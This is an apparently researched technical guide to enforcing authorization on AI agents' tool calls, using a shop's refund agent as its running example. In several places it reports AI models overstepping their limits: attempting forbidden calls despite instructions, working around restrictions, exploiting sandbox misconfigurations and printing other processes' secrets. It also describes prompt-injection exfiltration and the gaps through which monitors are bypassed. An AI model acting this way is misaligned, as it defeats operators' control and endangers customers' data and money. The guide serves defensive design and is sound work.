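A hook is much more useful for an agent that can't run code. The shop's support agent has a fixed list of functions and no shell, so a hook in its dispatcher covers every tool call the model can request. If a developer later adds a tool that runs scripts, the hook will no longer cover every call.

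### Checks that don't depend on the model

A rule in the agent's instructions is neither tamper-proof nor verifiable. Li and colleagues point out that the model may also ignore it, so it doesn't meet the "always invoked" requirement either. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a deterministic check outside the model before each tool runs.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured how often models ignore such a rule. The researchers told each model that high-risk tools required a signed token, then put a fake record in its context. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of cases, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The runtime checked the token separately and rejected every call without a valid one, regardless of which model made it.

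In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. If a tool call is refused, the model may therefore look for another route, even when no attacker is involved.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent's actions within a policy whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies each one correctly, which are the hard parts in practice.

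Some products, including Claude Code and Codex, can use a second model to approve an action before it runs. Li and colleagues made these monitors fail in five ways, such as returning an empty reply or dropping the connection. Both products blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Codex's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The researchers didn't try to trick the monitors, but an attacker could, because both monitors read text that the agent controls.

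A model-based monitor can still catch behavior that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It makes sense to use such a monitor alongside a deterministic check, but not instead of one.

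### Broker processes and sandboxes

A credential broker can also run as a separate process on the agent's machine. Suppose the shop moves the mail server's password into this broker. `send_email` then passes the broker a recipient and a message, and the broker logs in to the mail server only if the recipient is the customer in the current session.

The broker needs its own operating-system account. Li and colleagues found that a process can read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process under the same account. When they asked the model to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret each time, but the program did not require it to.

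*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a broker-like proxy between an agent and its MCP tools. The paper argues that ARM meets all three of Anderson's requirements: every tool call goes through it, the agent can't modify ARM's rules, and developers can test each layer of the policy separately. The first claim holds only if the agent has no other route to the tools.

For actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file, the shop needs an operating-system sandbox, in which the kernel restricts what a program can do. *Sandlock* (2026) uses two Linux features, Landlock to limit which files and network ports a program may use, and seccomp to filter its requests to the kernel. A supervisor process makes decisions that depend on what the program is doing at the time. The NSA recommends isolating each MCP tool with seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, or AppContainers on Windows.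 *AgentKernel* (2026) lists two ready-made options for agents, nono and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. nono can also keep credentials in a proxy.

These sandboxes share the machine's kernel with other programs, so a kernel flaw might let the agent escape. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, adds another barrier. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM for coding agents on Macs, reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, though it calls its evidence anecdotal.

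How well a sandbox protects depends on its configuration. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not protect completely if a tool can reach an unrestricted shell, an unsandboxed helper program or an unfiltered channel. Anthropic's review of its own evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox tooling, but it did find that models took advantage of various configuration mistakes.

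| Placement | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | Only for calls that go through the dispatcher | No, since it shares memory with the agent | The hook may be, but not the process around it |
| Broker with the credentials | For actions that need a credential only the broker has | Yes, if it has its own account and the agent can't change its files | Usually, if it does little else |
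| Operating-system sandbox | For the files, programs and connections it restricts | Yes, unless the kernel or virtual machine has a flaw | The rules are, but a shared kernel isn't |

Li and colleagues rate hooks higher, as both impossible to bypass and tamper-proof. Their rating covers only the paths that hooks check, and they acknowledge that deployed checks leave other paths open. They also rate sandboxes as fully verifiable. That seems generous, since the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and Anderson thought a far smaller operating system was too large to validate.

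The placements also differ in how selectively they can block calls. A hook receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can refuse an email to the wrong customer. A sandbox can block the connection to the mail server, but that stops all email. The shop should therefore use a broker for `send_email` and a sandbox for `read_attachment`. A hook is enough for `check_return_window` and `calculate_refund` because they have no effects outside the process.

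### Wrapping a stdio server

The shop may not be able to change the code of its stdio server, but it can put a wrapper between the agent and the server. The agent's configuration then starts the wrapper instead:

```json
{"mcpServers": {"shop-files": {
  "command": "sudo",
  "args": ["-n", "-u", "shop-files",
           "/opt/shop/mcp-check", "/opt/shop/file-server"]}}}
```

Here `sudo` starts the wrapper, `mcp-check`, under a separate account called `shop-files`. An administrator has to allow the agent's account to run this exact command as `shop-files` and nothing else. The wrapper then does the following:

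1. It starts the real server with a nearly empty environment.
2. It reads each line from the agent and parses the JSON message.
3. For a `tools/call` request, it sends the user, tool and arguments to the decision point.
4. If the answer is "allow", it writes a new message from the parsed values and sends that to the server. Otherwise it returns an error with the request's number.
5. It passes the server's replies back to the agent.

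Writing a new message in step 4 prevents an attack that uses duplicate fields. If a message contains the field `name` twice, the wrapper might read the first value and the server the second. The wrapper would then approve `read_policy` while the server ran `read_attachment`.

The wrapper also has to identify which customer the agent is working for, and the tool's arguments can't be trusted for this. The simplest solution is to start one wrapper per customer session and have the agent's program pass it a signed token for that customer at startup. This also prevents a server from reusing one caller's authorization for another, a problem Huang and colleagues found.

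By default, a program inherits the environment variables of the process that started it, so a file server might receive the keys for the payments service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends giving each tool a controlled set of variables, and credentials only when explicitly granted. `read_policy` and `read_attachment` need no credentials. If a server needs a credential, the wrapper should pass it a single short-lived key with the fewest possible permissions.

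The server should also run in a sandbox that lets it read the policy and attachment folders and blocks everything else, including the network. If an attacker places a link to the password file in the attachment folder, a wrapper that checks only the path's text would approve the request, but the kernel would refuse to open the file.

An agent with a shell could start `/opt/shop/file-server` itself and skip the wrapper. The server would then run under the agent's own account. If that account has no permission to read customers' photos, the server can't open them.

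### Sub-agents in the same process

Because a sub-agent in the same process shares its parent's credentials, services outside the process can't tell the two apart. Li and colleagues tested nine combinations of product and permission mode to see whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder. In all 45 runs, it could do so exactly when its parent could.

A parent may also be unable to tell who wrote a message. The researchers had a sub-agent add a false sender label to its own report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted reports so that such a label couldn't pass as a real one. Codex CLI put the report under a plain-text label, so the false label couldn't be told apart from a real one. The study didn't test whether this changed what the parent model did, but either way, a check shouldn't take a sub-agent's identity from text.

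The dispatcher can keep a separate session for each sub-agent, containing the user's identity, the sub-agent's name and a shorter list of tools. The model can't edit this session, so the `authorize` step can give a sub-agent fewer permissions than its parent. The restriction works only if nothing in the process runs code the model wrote, since such code could call any function directly.

A sub-agent that reads strangers' emails or runs commands is risky enough to need its own process. The shop can then give it a separate account, sandbox and workload identity, and other services can refuse its calls without refusing the parent's. A separate process takes more memory and setup, so it probably isn't worthwhile for a sub-agent that only compares dates.

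### Faramesh and its claim that nothing can bypass it

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a paper from January, proposes a mandatory check between an agent and anything that carries out its actions. Faramesh first turns each proposed call into a standard record, which removes differences in wording, field order and format. A record for the shop's refund email might look like this (the values are invented):

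```json
{"actor": "support-agent for customer-7731",
 "target": "mail-server",
 "operation": "send",
 "resource": "customer-7731",
 "parameters": {"template": "refund-confirmation", "order_id": "48213"},
 "blast_radius": "one recipient",
 "context": {"environment": "production"}}
```

Faramesh computes a hash of this record and checks the record against the current policy and the system's state, such as how much the shop has refunded that day. It then permits, defers or denies the action. A deferred action waits for something such as a person's approval, and then Faramesh evaluates it again. If Faramesh can't reach a decision, the action doesn't run.

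When Faramesh permits a call, it issues a signed artifact tied to the hash. The executor, the component that carries out the action, must reject any request without a valid artifact. By default, each artifact works only once, so an agent that repeats a refund request after a timeout doesn't pay the customer twice. In a test with a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. The policy must make exceptions for calls such as `get_order`, which the agent may need to repeat.

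On a desktop-class Apple computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. Fatmi also tried to bypass the check by calling tools directly, by using a different client library, and by reusing old artifacts. None of these methods succeeded in 10,000 tries each.

The paper calls the check "non-bypassable by construction", but this holds only if executors follow Faramesh's decisions and every path to an action goes through the check, both of which the paper lists as assumptions. The test executor met both conditions because Fatmi built it to require an artifact, but the Linux kernel doesn't require one when an agent's shell command deletes a file. The claim is more convincing where the executor is a broker that holds the only copy of a credential. If a developer embeds Faramesh in the agent's process, which the paper also permits, the check is as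 easy to tamper with as any other hook.

One of the paper's results also seems to conflict with the claim. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid artifact, and reports 99.93% in normal operation. Taken literally, this means an action ran without a valid artifact in 7 of every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, so the test may have counted some attempts as uncovered even though no action ran.

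The conversion to standard records must never give two actions with different effects the same record. In the paper's sample trace, an email whose body ends in a space produces the same hash as one without the space. This is harmless in an email, but a space in a shell command can change which files the command deletes, as in the problem Zhou found.

### Kairos, a monitor outside the agent

A newer system avoids the problem of hidden routes by checking the effects of tool calls rather than the calls themselves. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a microVM whose only ways out are a shared folder, a network proxy and a terminal. File writes go through the same monitor whether they come from a file tool, a shell command or a script. The proxy decrypts network requests so that the monitor can read them.

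The monitor first checks each effect against the rules, and Kairos refuses it if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as an email's recipient, come from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to that destination. If both are true, Kairos releases the effect. If not, it defers the decision.

While a decision is pending, the agent can often keep working. Kairos writes file changes to a temporary copy and holds back outgoing requests, giving the agent a stand-in reply. In the paper's example, a malicious setup guide leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone commits code. The write alone looks like normal setup, so Kairos defers it. When the script later tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the request and discards the script. A second language model or a person makes the deferred decisions, but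 neither can override the policy's refusal.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads. They compared Kairos with two systems that check tool calls: Progent, which uses a policy that a model writes for each task, and CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps as a program before the agent reads outside content. The agent used GPT-4.1.

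| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

Without an attack, Kairos's policy released 83% of the effects by itself, and the second model released all but one of the rest. Under attack, the policy released 72%, and the second model blocked more than half of the rest, or at least 14% of all effects.

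Kairos did worse on harder tests. When the attacker rewrote its instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1%, down from 55.5% without Kairos, because later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was holding back.

None of these tests used the microVM. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos to the simulated tool calls, which include names and arguments. At a real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and network requests, and would probably have to defer more decisions. It also tracks data by matching text, so an agent that encoded a customer's address before sending it could hide where the address came from.

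### Time added by the checks

Hempel and colleagues did measure the microVM's delay, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The second model's decisions added more overhead, increasing the system's token use by 17.7% without an attack and 33.6% under attack.

CATP's hook took about 85 milliseconds per call. At that speed, checking all ten calls in the refund would add 0.85 seconds to the customer's wait, and checking a task with 100 calls would add 8.5 seconds. In the product that *Persona-Execution Separation* measured, the checks took less than 0.2% of the total time.

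Using a language model for every decision is much slower. *ToolFence* (2026) approves calls without using a model if they match a plan for the task, and sends only the others for review. On 200 AgentDojo cases, this raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns against skipping checks on low-stakes calls to save time, because an attacker can exploit the unchecked calls. `read_attachment`, for example, could read the password file, even though it might look low-stakes.

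## Deciding what each call may do

Every enforcement point, whether a gateway, server, broker or hook, needs a policy to apply. The shop's managers might describe theirs as "pay small refunds and have somebody look at the bigger ones". A decision point can't apply that policy without exact amounts, a reliable source for each fact, and a record of the refunds it has already allowed.

### What the decision depends on

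| Input | In the refund example | Where it comes from | Can the model change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | `customer-7731` | Signed token | No |
| Agent | `refund-agent` | Signed token or workload identity | No |
| Tool | `pay_refund` | The call | Yes |
| Arguments | Order 48213, $120 | The call | Yes |
| Earlier calls | $90 refunded an hour ago | A record kept outside the agent | Not if the agent can't write to the record |

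The model may choose the tool and the arguments because they only describe the request. The policy checks them against facts the model can't supply or change. For a refund, one of those facts is who owns the order, which must come from the orders database.

Earlier calls matter because a call that is harmless alone can be dangerous after another one. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction hidden in the untrusted content and leak the private data. The shop's support agent has all three through `get_customer`, `read_attachment` and `send_email`. A policy that checks each call separately would allow the whole sequence, but one that tracks earlier calls could require approval for any outgoing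 email once the agent has opened a stranger's file.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Role-based rules are the simplest kind. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that uses a matrix with a row for each role and a column for each tool, where a 1 means the role may use the tool. The matrix is quick to look up and easy to review, but it can't restrict calls by amount or order number. The shop could create one role for refunds up to $100 and another for refunds up to $1,000, but it would soon have many roles.

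Attribute-based rules compare facts about the user, the agent, the request and the thing it affects, so they can, for example, limit a refund to $100. Relationship-based rules follow links in a graph. In AuthZed's example, the decision point checks whether a user belongs to a team that owns a project, and whether that project gives access to a database table. Google developed this approach in its Zanzibar system.

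| Rule | Role-based | Attribute-based | Relationship-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent may pay refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A refund may not exceed $100 | Only with a separate role | Yes | Not from the links alone |
| The order must belong to the customer | No | Yes, if the request includes the owner | Yes |
| A regional manager may see orders from every store in the region | Only with a role for each region | Yes, if each order lists its region | Yes, and it adjusts when a store changes region |
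| Refunds may not exceed $100 in 30 days | No | Yes, if something supplies the total | No |

Companies can combine them. Pan and Hou's system first looks up the role in the matrix, then restricts the call to the caller's part of the organization. A store manager's agent may search support tickets, but only those from the manager's own store. For the shop, attributes are probably enough, because a customer's link to an order is a single field in the database.

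### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

A gateway can remove forbidden tools from the list it returns to an agent. AWS's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors* includes sample code in which one function filters the list and another checks the caller's permissions again on every `tools/call`. Red Hat's gateway also does both.

The check at call time is necessary because an agent can request a tool that isn't on its list. The model might have got the tool's name from an earlier conversation, documentation or an attacker's message. The list also goes out of date if an administrator withdraws a permission after the agent fetched it. Finally, the list doesn't restrict arguments. The support agent needs `update_order` for its own customer's order, so the tool has to stay on the list, but a call that changes another customer's order must fail.

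Pan and Hou's system shows everyone in a customer organization all the tools published there and applies the narrower limits only when someone uses a tool. That seems reasonable as long as the tools' names and descriptions aren't secret.

Filtering is still worthwhile because, as AWS notes, a model that chooses among hundreds of tools is more likely to pick the wrong one. But the shop should be careful with AWS's sample code, because a permission that names a whole server covers every tool on it, including any that a developer adds later. Permissions for single tools avoid this.

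### Tool labels

MCP servers can label their tools. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` means it may delete or overwrite something, `idempotentHint` means repeating the call is safe, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside parties. The server's developer writes these labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code, so a tool labeled read-only could still delete files.

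Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it can't trust. As a compromise, the specification calls every label a hint and requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. By default, a client should assume that an unlabeled tool can change and destroy things. Many servers don't label their tools, though, and Model Context Protocol reports that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

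Even an accurate label isn't enough to authorize a call, because it describes the tool and not the caller. `get_customer` is correctly labeled read-only, but an attacker may use it to read a stranger's address.

Labels can still help a company decide which calls on its own servers need confirmation. For third-party servers, someone at the company should review each tool and record in the company's policy whether the tool changes data. They should review that record again whenever the tool's definition changes.

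### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Suppose the shop wants to pay refunds of up to $100 immediately, send larger ones up to $1,000 to an employee, and refuse anything above that. The payments service enforces the policy. It takes the agent's and the customer's identities from the token and the order's owner from the orders database. Amounts are in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers.

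```cedar
// Up to $100: pay at once
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents <= 10000
};

// Over $100 and up to $1,000: send to an employee
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"submit_for_approval",
  resource is Order
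) when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  context.amountCents > 10000 &&
  context.amountCents <= 100000
};
```

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so sending a refund to a person has to be an action of its own. The payments service first queries `pay_refund`. If the answer is "deny", it queries `submit_for_approval`, and if that is also "deny", it refuses the refund. Four calls would go as follows:

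| Refund | Customer's own order? | `pay_refund` | `submit_for_approval` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Yes | Allow | Not queried | Paid |
| $120 | Yes | Deny | Allow | An employee decides |
| $1,500 | Yes | Deny | Deny | Refused |
| $60 | No | Deny | Deny | Refused |

No rule covers refunds over $1,000, so Cedar denies them. It denies any request that no `permit` rule covers, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, so the shop could add one to stop all refunds during a suspected attack.

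The ownership condition is safer inside each `permit` rule than in a single `forbid` rule, because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. If an order's record had no owner, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule, and another rule could then allow the refund. With the condition inside each `permit`, a missing owner leads to a refusal.

Limits are easy to get slightly wrong. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests for `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The shop should test amounts on both sides of each limit, here $100.00, $100.01, $1,000.00 and $1,000.01.

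### Five refunds of $90

Now suppose one customer requests five refunds of $90 each, for five different orders. Every request is under $100, so the policy pays them all, and the customer gets $450 without anybody looking at it. The policy needs a running total. If the payments service adds up the customer's refunds over the last 30 days and supplies the result as `refundedCents`, the limit in the `pay_refund` rule becomes:

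```cedar
context.refundedCents + context.amountCents <= 10000
```

Both limits in the other rule need the same sum. The results then change from the second refund on (assuming that the employee approves each one):

| Refund | Total including this one | Limit on each refund | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | Paid | Paid |
| 2 | $180 | Paid | An employee decides |
| 3 | $270 | Paid | An employee decides |
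| 4 | $360 | Paid | An employee decides |
| 5 | $450 | Paid | An employee decides |

The drawback is that an honest customer who got an $80 refund last week and requests a $40 one today also has to wait for an employee. The shop can use its past refunds to estimate how often this would happen before it chooses the period and the limit.

AWS has added running totals to its policy service. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, such as requiring an approval first or limiting how often an action runs. The rules are written in Dogwood, a Cedar-compatible language with a `sum_within` operator that adds up amounts over a period. According to InfoQ (2026), the service calculates the total from its record of past events and passes it to Cedar as a context field, much like `refundedCents`. But these rules cover only one session. If each new chat starts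 a new session, a customer could reset the total by opening a new chat for each refund. The shop should therefore keep the total in the payments database, under the customer's identity.

Requests that arrive together can also get past a limit on the total. In an example from AWS that InfoQ describes, three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has settled. A rule that adds up completed transfers computes a total of zero each time and allows all three. The five refunds could get through in the same way. To prevent this, the payments service should check the total and add the new amount in a single database transaction, then subtract it if the payment fails.

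Limiting each customer's total refunds doesn't stop someone with many accounts. A daily limit on everything the refund agent pays out would at least cap the loss.

### Approval by a person

An employee who reviews the $120 refund can notice problems the policy doesn't cover, such as a photo that shows a different coffee machine. The employee can also judge the refund independently of the agent if the approval screen shows the order, amount and refund history from the shop's own databases. A summary written by the agent could repeat false claims from a malicious message.

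An approval should apply to one exact call. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $120 refund and then pay $900. Pan and Hou's system saves the call's arguments when it suspends the call and continues only after approval. The payments service should also check the policy again before it pays, because the customer may have received another refund in the meantime.

AWS recommends giving approval requests a time limit and an escalation path, so that a missing answer doesn't silently block a legitimate action. An unanswered refund request should never count as approved, but after an hour, say, it could go to a second employee.

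Approval gets weaker as the number of requests grows. Suppose the shop handles 3,000 refunds a day and 600 of them need approval. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of work a day. One employee working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have 48 seconds for each request and would probably start approving them without looking closely.

There is little published evidence for this effect. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), argues that people who have to approve every action miss things over time. Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, says in Lichtenberg's *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI* (2026) that having a person approve actions "doesn't scale", but AWS sells an alternative. These are experienced people's opinions,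 and none gives the share of bad requests that approvers let through. A company can measure its own share by occasionally adding test requests that an attentive employee would refuse.

The obvious remedy is to send people fewer approval requests. Pan and Hou's system gives each tool a risk level, then raises it by one step if a call affects more than ten items or can't be undone, and lowers it by one step if the call affects a single item. Only calls above a set level need approval. The steps are crude, since an irreversible action raises the level no more than a large batch does, but a company can adjust them. Snap asks people to approve an agent's access to a destructive tool rather than each use of it, which leads to far fewer requests. That wouldn't work for refunds, where the tool is the same every time and the risk depends on the amount.

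### A central decision service or local copies

The shop can run one decision service that every enforcement point queries over the network, or put a copy of the policy next to each enforcement point. With a central service, a policy change takes effect on the next call, and one log contains all the decisions. But each query requires a network trip. If a check takes 5 milliseconds, ten successive checks add 50 milliseconds, which few customers would notice.

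Failures are the bigger concern. If each check fails independently 0.1% of the time and a failure blocks the call, a task with ten checks has about a 99% chance of completing (0.999^10). That chance falls to about 90% with 100 checks and 37% with 1,000. Lichtenberg gives the same 37% figure for an agent that gets each of 1,000 steps right 99.9% of the time.

Retrying each failed check once prevents most of these task failures. If the retry also fails 0.1% of the time, both attempts fail once in a million checks, and the ten-check task completes 99.999% of the time. The enforcement point should send the same request number with the retry so that the running total doesn't count the refund twice.

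Retries don't help if the whole service is down, because then the failures aren't independent. A service that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and no task that needs a decision can finish during that time.

A local copy avoids the network trip and the outage. But it keeps applying the old policy until it receives an update, so an agent could keep a permission that an administrator has withdrawn. Each copy should therefore have a version number, logged with every decision, and should stop allowing calls once it is too old. It should also run in a separate process from the agent, which could otherwise alter it.

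Running totals don't work with separate copies. If each of five enforcement points kept its own total, five refunds of $90 could go to five different ones, and each would count only $90. The best arrangement for the shop is probably to copy the rules, which rarely change, and keep the refund totals in one database, which the payments service has to contact anyway to pay a refund.

### When the decision service is down

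Refusing everything during an outage is safe but stops the shop's support. Allowing everything lets an attacker turn off the checks by overloading the decision service, and an agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident. So the right response depends on the call:

| Call | Response during an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `check_return_window` | Continue | It only compares dates |
| `read_policy` | Continue, if it can open only the returns policy | The policy is public |
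| `get_order` | Continue for a few minutes with a local copy of the rules | The copy can still check who owns the order |
| `update_order`, `send_email` | Refuse and try again later | A wrong change or a leaked address is hard to undo |
| Refund payment | Refuse and keep the request in a queue | A short delay costs much less than a wrong payment |
| Freezing a suspicious payment | Continue | Refusing could do more harm than a mistaken freeze |

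If a call continues without any decision, even from a local copy, the enforcement point should log it as unchecked.

If the decision service is down, it is safer for the runtime to pause the task until the service is back than to refuse the call, because a model that receives an unexplained refusal may try another tool.

### AWS's policy service for agents

AWS has offered a policy service for AgentCore, its platform for agents, since March 3, 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company attaches Cedar policies to an AgentCore Gateway, which checks every request against them. Security staff can change the policies without touching the agent's code. They can also write a rule in ordinary language, which the service converts to Cedar.

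The gateway builds each Cedar request from the token and the tool call. The token's subject becomes the principal, the tool becomes the action, and the arguments become the context. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the resource is always the gateway and that companies can't define their own types. The shop's policy would have to change to work there, because it needs an `Order` type with an owner. The shop could keep the amount limits in AgentCore and check ownership either in the payments service or in a function the gateway runs before each call.

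Companies can run new policies in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records decisions without blocking anything. This is a good way to find mistakes before they affect customers. But if somebody forgets to switch to enforcement, forbidden calls will still run, even though the logs show a decision for every call.

AWS's *Limitations* and its list of quotas give these limits:

| Limit | Value | Adjustable? |
|---|---|---|
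| Size of one policy | 10 KB | No |
| All policies for one gateway | 200 KB | No |
| Policies in one policy engine | 1,000 | No |
| Combined description of all tools | 400 KB | No |
| Tool calls and listings through the gateways | 200 per second | Yes |
| Decimal numbers | Four decimal places | No |
| Text matching | Wildcards only, no regular expressions | No |

The size limit matters more than the number of policies. The refund rules above take about 250 bytes each, so 800 of them would use up the 200 KB. A shop with thousands of customers can't write a rule for each one and has to use attributes instead. The default call rate seems generous, since Snap's gateway averages about 19 calls per second (roughly 11.6 million a week), although its peaks will be well above that.

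On December 1, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks the policies themselves. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and tool-call logs. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic, then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent isn't approved to access (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. The approved rules then run in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox.

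Greenlight is more thorough than testing because it searches for any sequence of calls that breaks a stated limit, whereas a tester who tried single refunds might never think of trying five in a row. If Greenlight finds no such sequence, that amounts to a proof, but only for the rules as written. If the shop never states a limit on the total, five refunds of $90 don't violate anything. The analyst Frank Dickson writes in CBINEWS that the proof depends on tools reporting their actions accurately, and that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another.

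Greenlight doesn't yet support systems with several agents, so it couldn't analyze the support agent and the refund agent together. Its permission check also covers only the gateway and runtime that a company names. According to AWS's documentation, as Dickson quotes it, the check doesn't rule out the agent reaching another gateway.

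## Testing for unchecked routes and monitoring them in operation

The shop can look for unchecked routes by sending requests that some component should refuse and seeing whether any succeed. But people test only the routes they have thought of, so the shop also needs records and alerts that show when a real call runs without an authorization decision.

### Six calls that should fail

Each test tries to change a test order with `update_order`.

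| Test | Expected refusal | What a success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Call the orders service directly from the support agent's host | The connection times out, or 401 if only the gateway can get a valid token | The network policy isn't working, and the service accepts callers other than the gateway |
| Use a token issued for the meeting-room server | 401 | The server doesn't check the audience, so a token stolen from another server works here |
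| Call from an agent that isn't in the registry | 403, or a failed TLS connection | Some rule admits any program on the internal network |
| Declare the November 2025 version of MCP | 400 | A client can name one tool in the headers and another in the body |
| Use a grant that covers only reading | 403 | The server checks who is calling but not what the caller may do |
| Call while the decision service is down | An error after a short timeout | The enforcement point allows calls when it can't get a decision |

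A refusal proves little unless the call would otherwise have worked. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), for example, a server must reject any request that lacks required metadata with status 400. A tester who forgot the metadata could mistake that for a successful authorization check. Each test should therefore start with a permitted call and then change one thing:

```python
def test_token_for_another_service():
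    good = token(audience="orders", scope="orders.update")
    bad = token(audience="meeting-rooms", scope="orders.update")

    assert update_order(good, status="test-1").http == 200
    assert update_order(bad, status="test-2").http == 401
    assert database_status("TEST-ORDER") == "test-1"
```

The last line checks both calls, because the order's status is `test-1` only if the first call changed the order and the second didn't. The HTTP status alone can't reliably show whether a call was refused. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), servers report many failures inside an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, so a refusal by a service behind the MCP server may arrive with HTTP status 200.

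The test has to open the direct connection from the agent's own host and under the agent's account, since network rules may treat an engineer's laptop differently. If the orders service checks every call itself, it can safely accept the connection, so the test should then send a forbidden change and expect a 403 response.

If the token for the wrong service works, the tester should repeat the call without a token. If the second call also works, the server doesn't check tokens at all. If it fails, the server requires a token but doesn't check its audience.

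For the unregistered agent, the tester should copy the support agent's name into `clientInfo`, the field where a client states its name and version. MCP doesn't verify this field and advises against using it for security decisions. If the call succeeds only with the copied name, some component is using the field to authorize calls.

The version test needs a raw HTTP request, because a client library that supports old and new versions may respond to a refusal by falling back to an older version. Model Context Protocol requires a server that doesn't support the declared version to return error code -32022 and list the versions it does support. A gateway may return a plain 400 instead. Körbächer warns that the July revision renumbered this code from -32004, so a test based on older documentation may look for the wrong code. The tester should also send a request without the version header, because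 a server that supports very old clients may treat a missing header as the March 2025 version.

If the shop deliberately sends older traffic to a proxy that reads the body, the test should send a call with `get_order` in the headers and `update_order` in the body. The proxy should refuse the call because the body contains `update_order`.

To test a tool outside the agent's grant, the tester has to send the call directly. If the tester prompts the agent's model instead, the model might not make the call, and the authorization check would never run. Some servers hide forbidden tools and return "unknown tool". That is a valid refusal, but a misspelled name produces the same error, which is another reason to try a permitted call first.

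Testing one forbidden tool per agent covers only a small sample of what the policy forbids. A script can read the policy and try every forbidden pair of agent and tool on a test copy of the system. With 20 agents and 1,100 tools, about as many tools as Snap has, this takes at most 22,000 calls, which would run in about 18 minutes at 20 calls a second.

For the outage test, the tester blocks the enforcement point's connection to the decision service on a test copy and waits for any cached decisions to expire. Slow responses from the decision service need a separate test, because some software handles a timeout differently from a failed connection. Calls that the shop allows during an outage, such as `check_return_window`, should still work.

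These tests don't cover calls on the agent's own machine. To test those, the tester can use the agent's account to start the file server without its wrapper, then call `read_attachment` on a file planted outside the attachment folder. The operating system should refuse to open the file. Another test can call `send_email` with a test address that doesn't belong to the customer in the session.

The testing tools need protection too. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers under development, that let attackers run commands through crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

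### When to repeat the tests

The shop should run the tests at every deployment and policy change, and whenever somebody adds a tool server. A change to one component can break a check in another. For example, a new sidecar setting might let unencrypted connections through even though nobody changed the policy.

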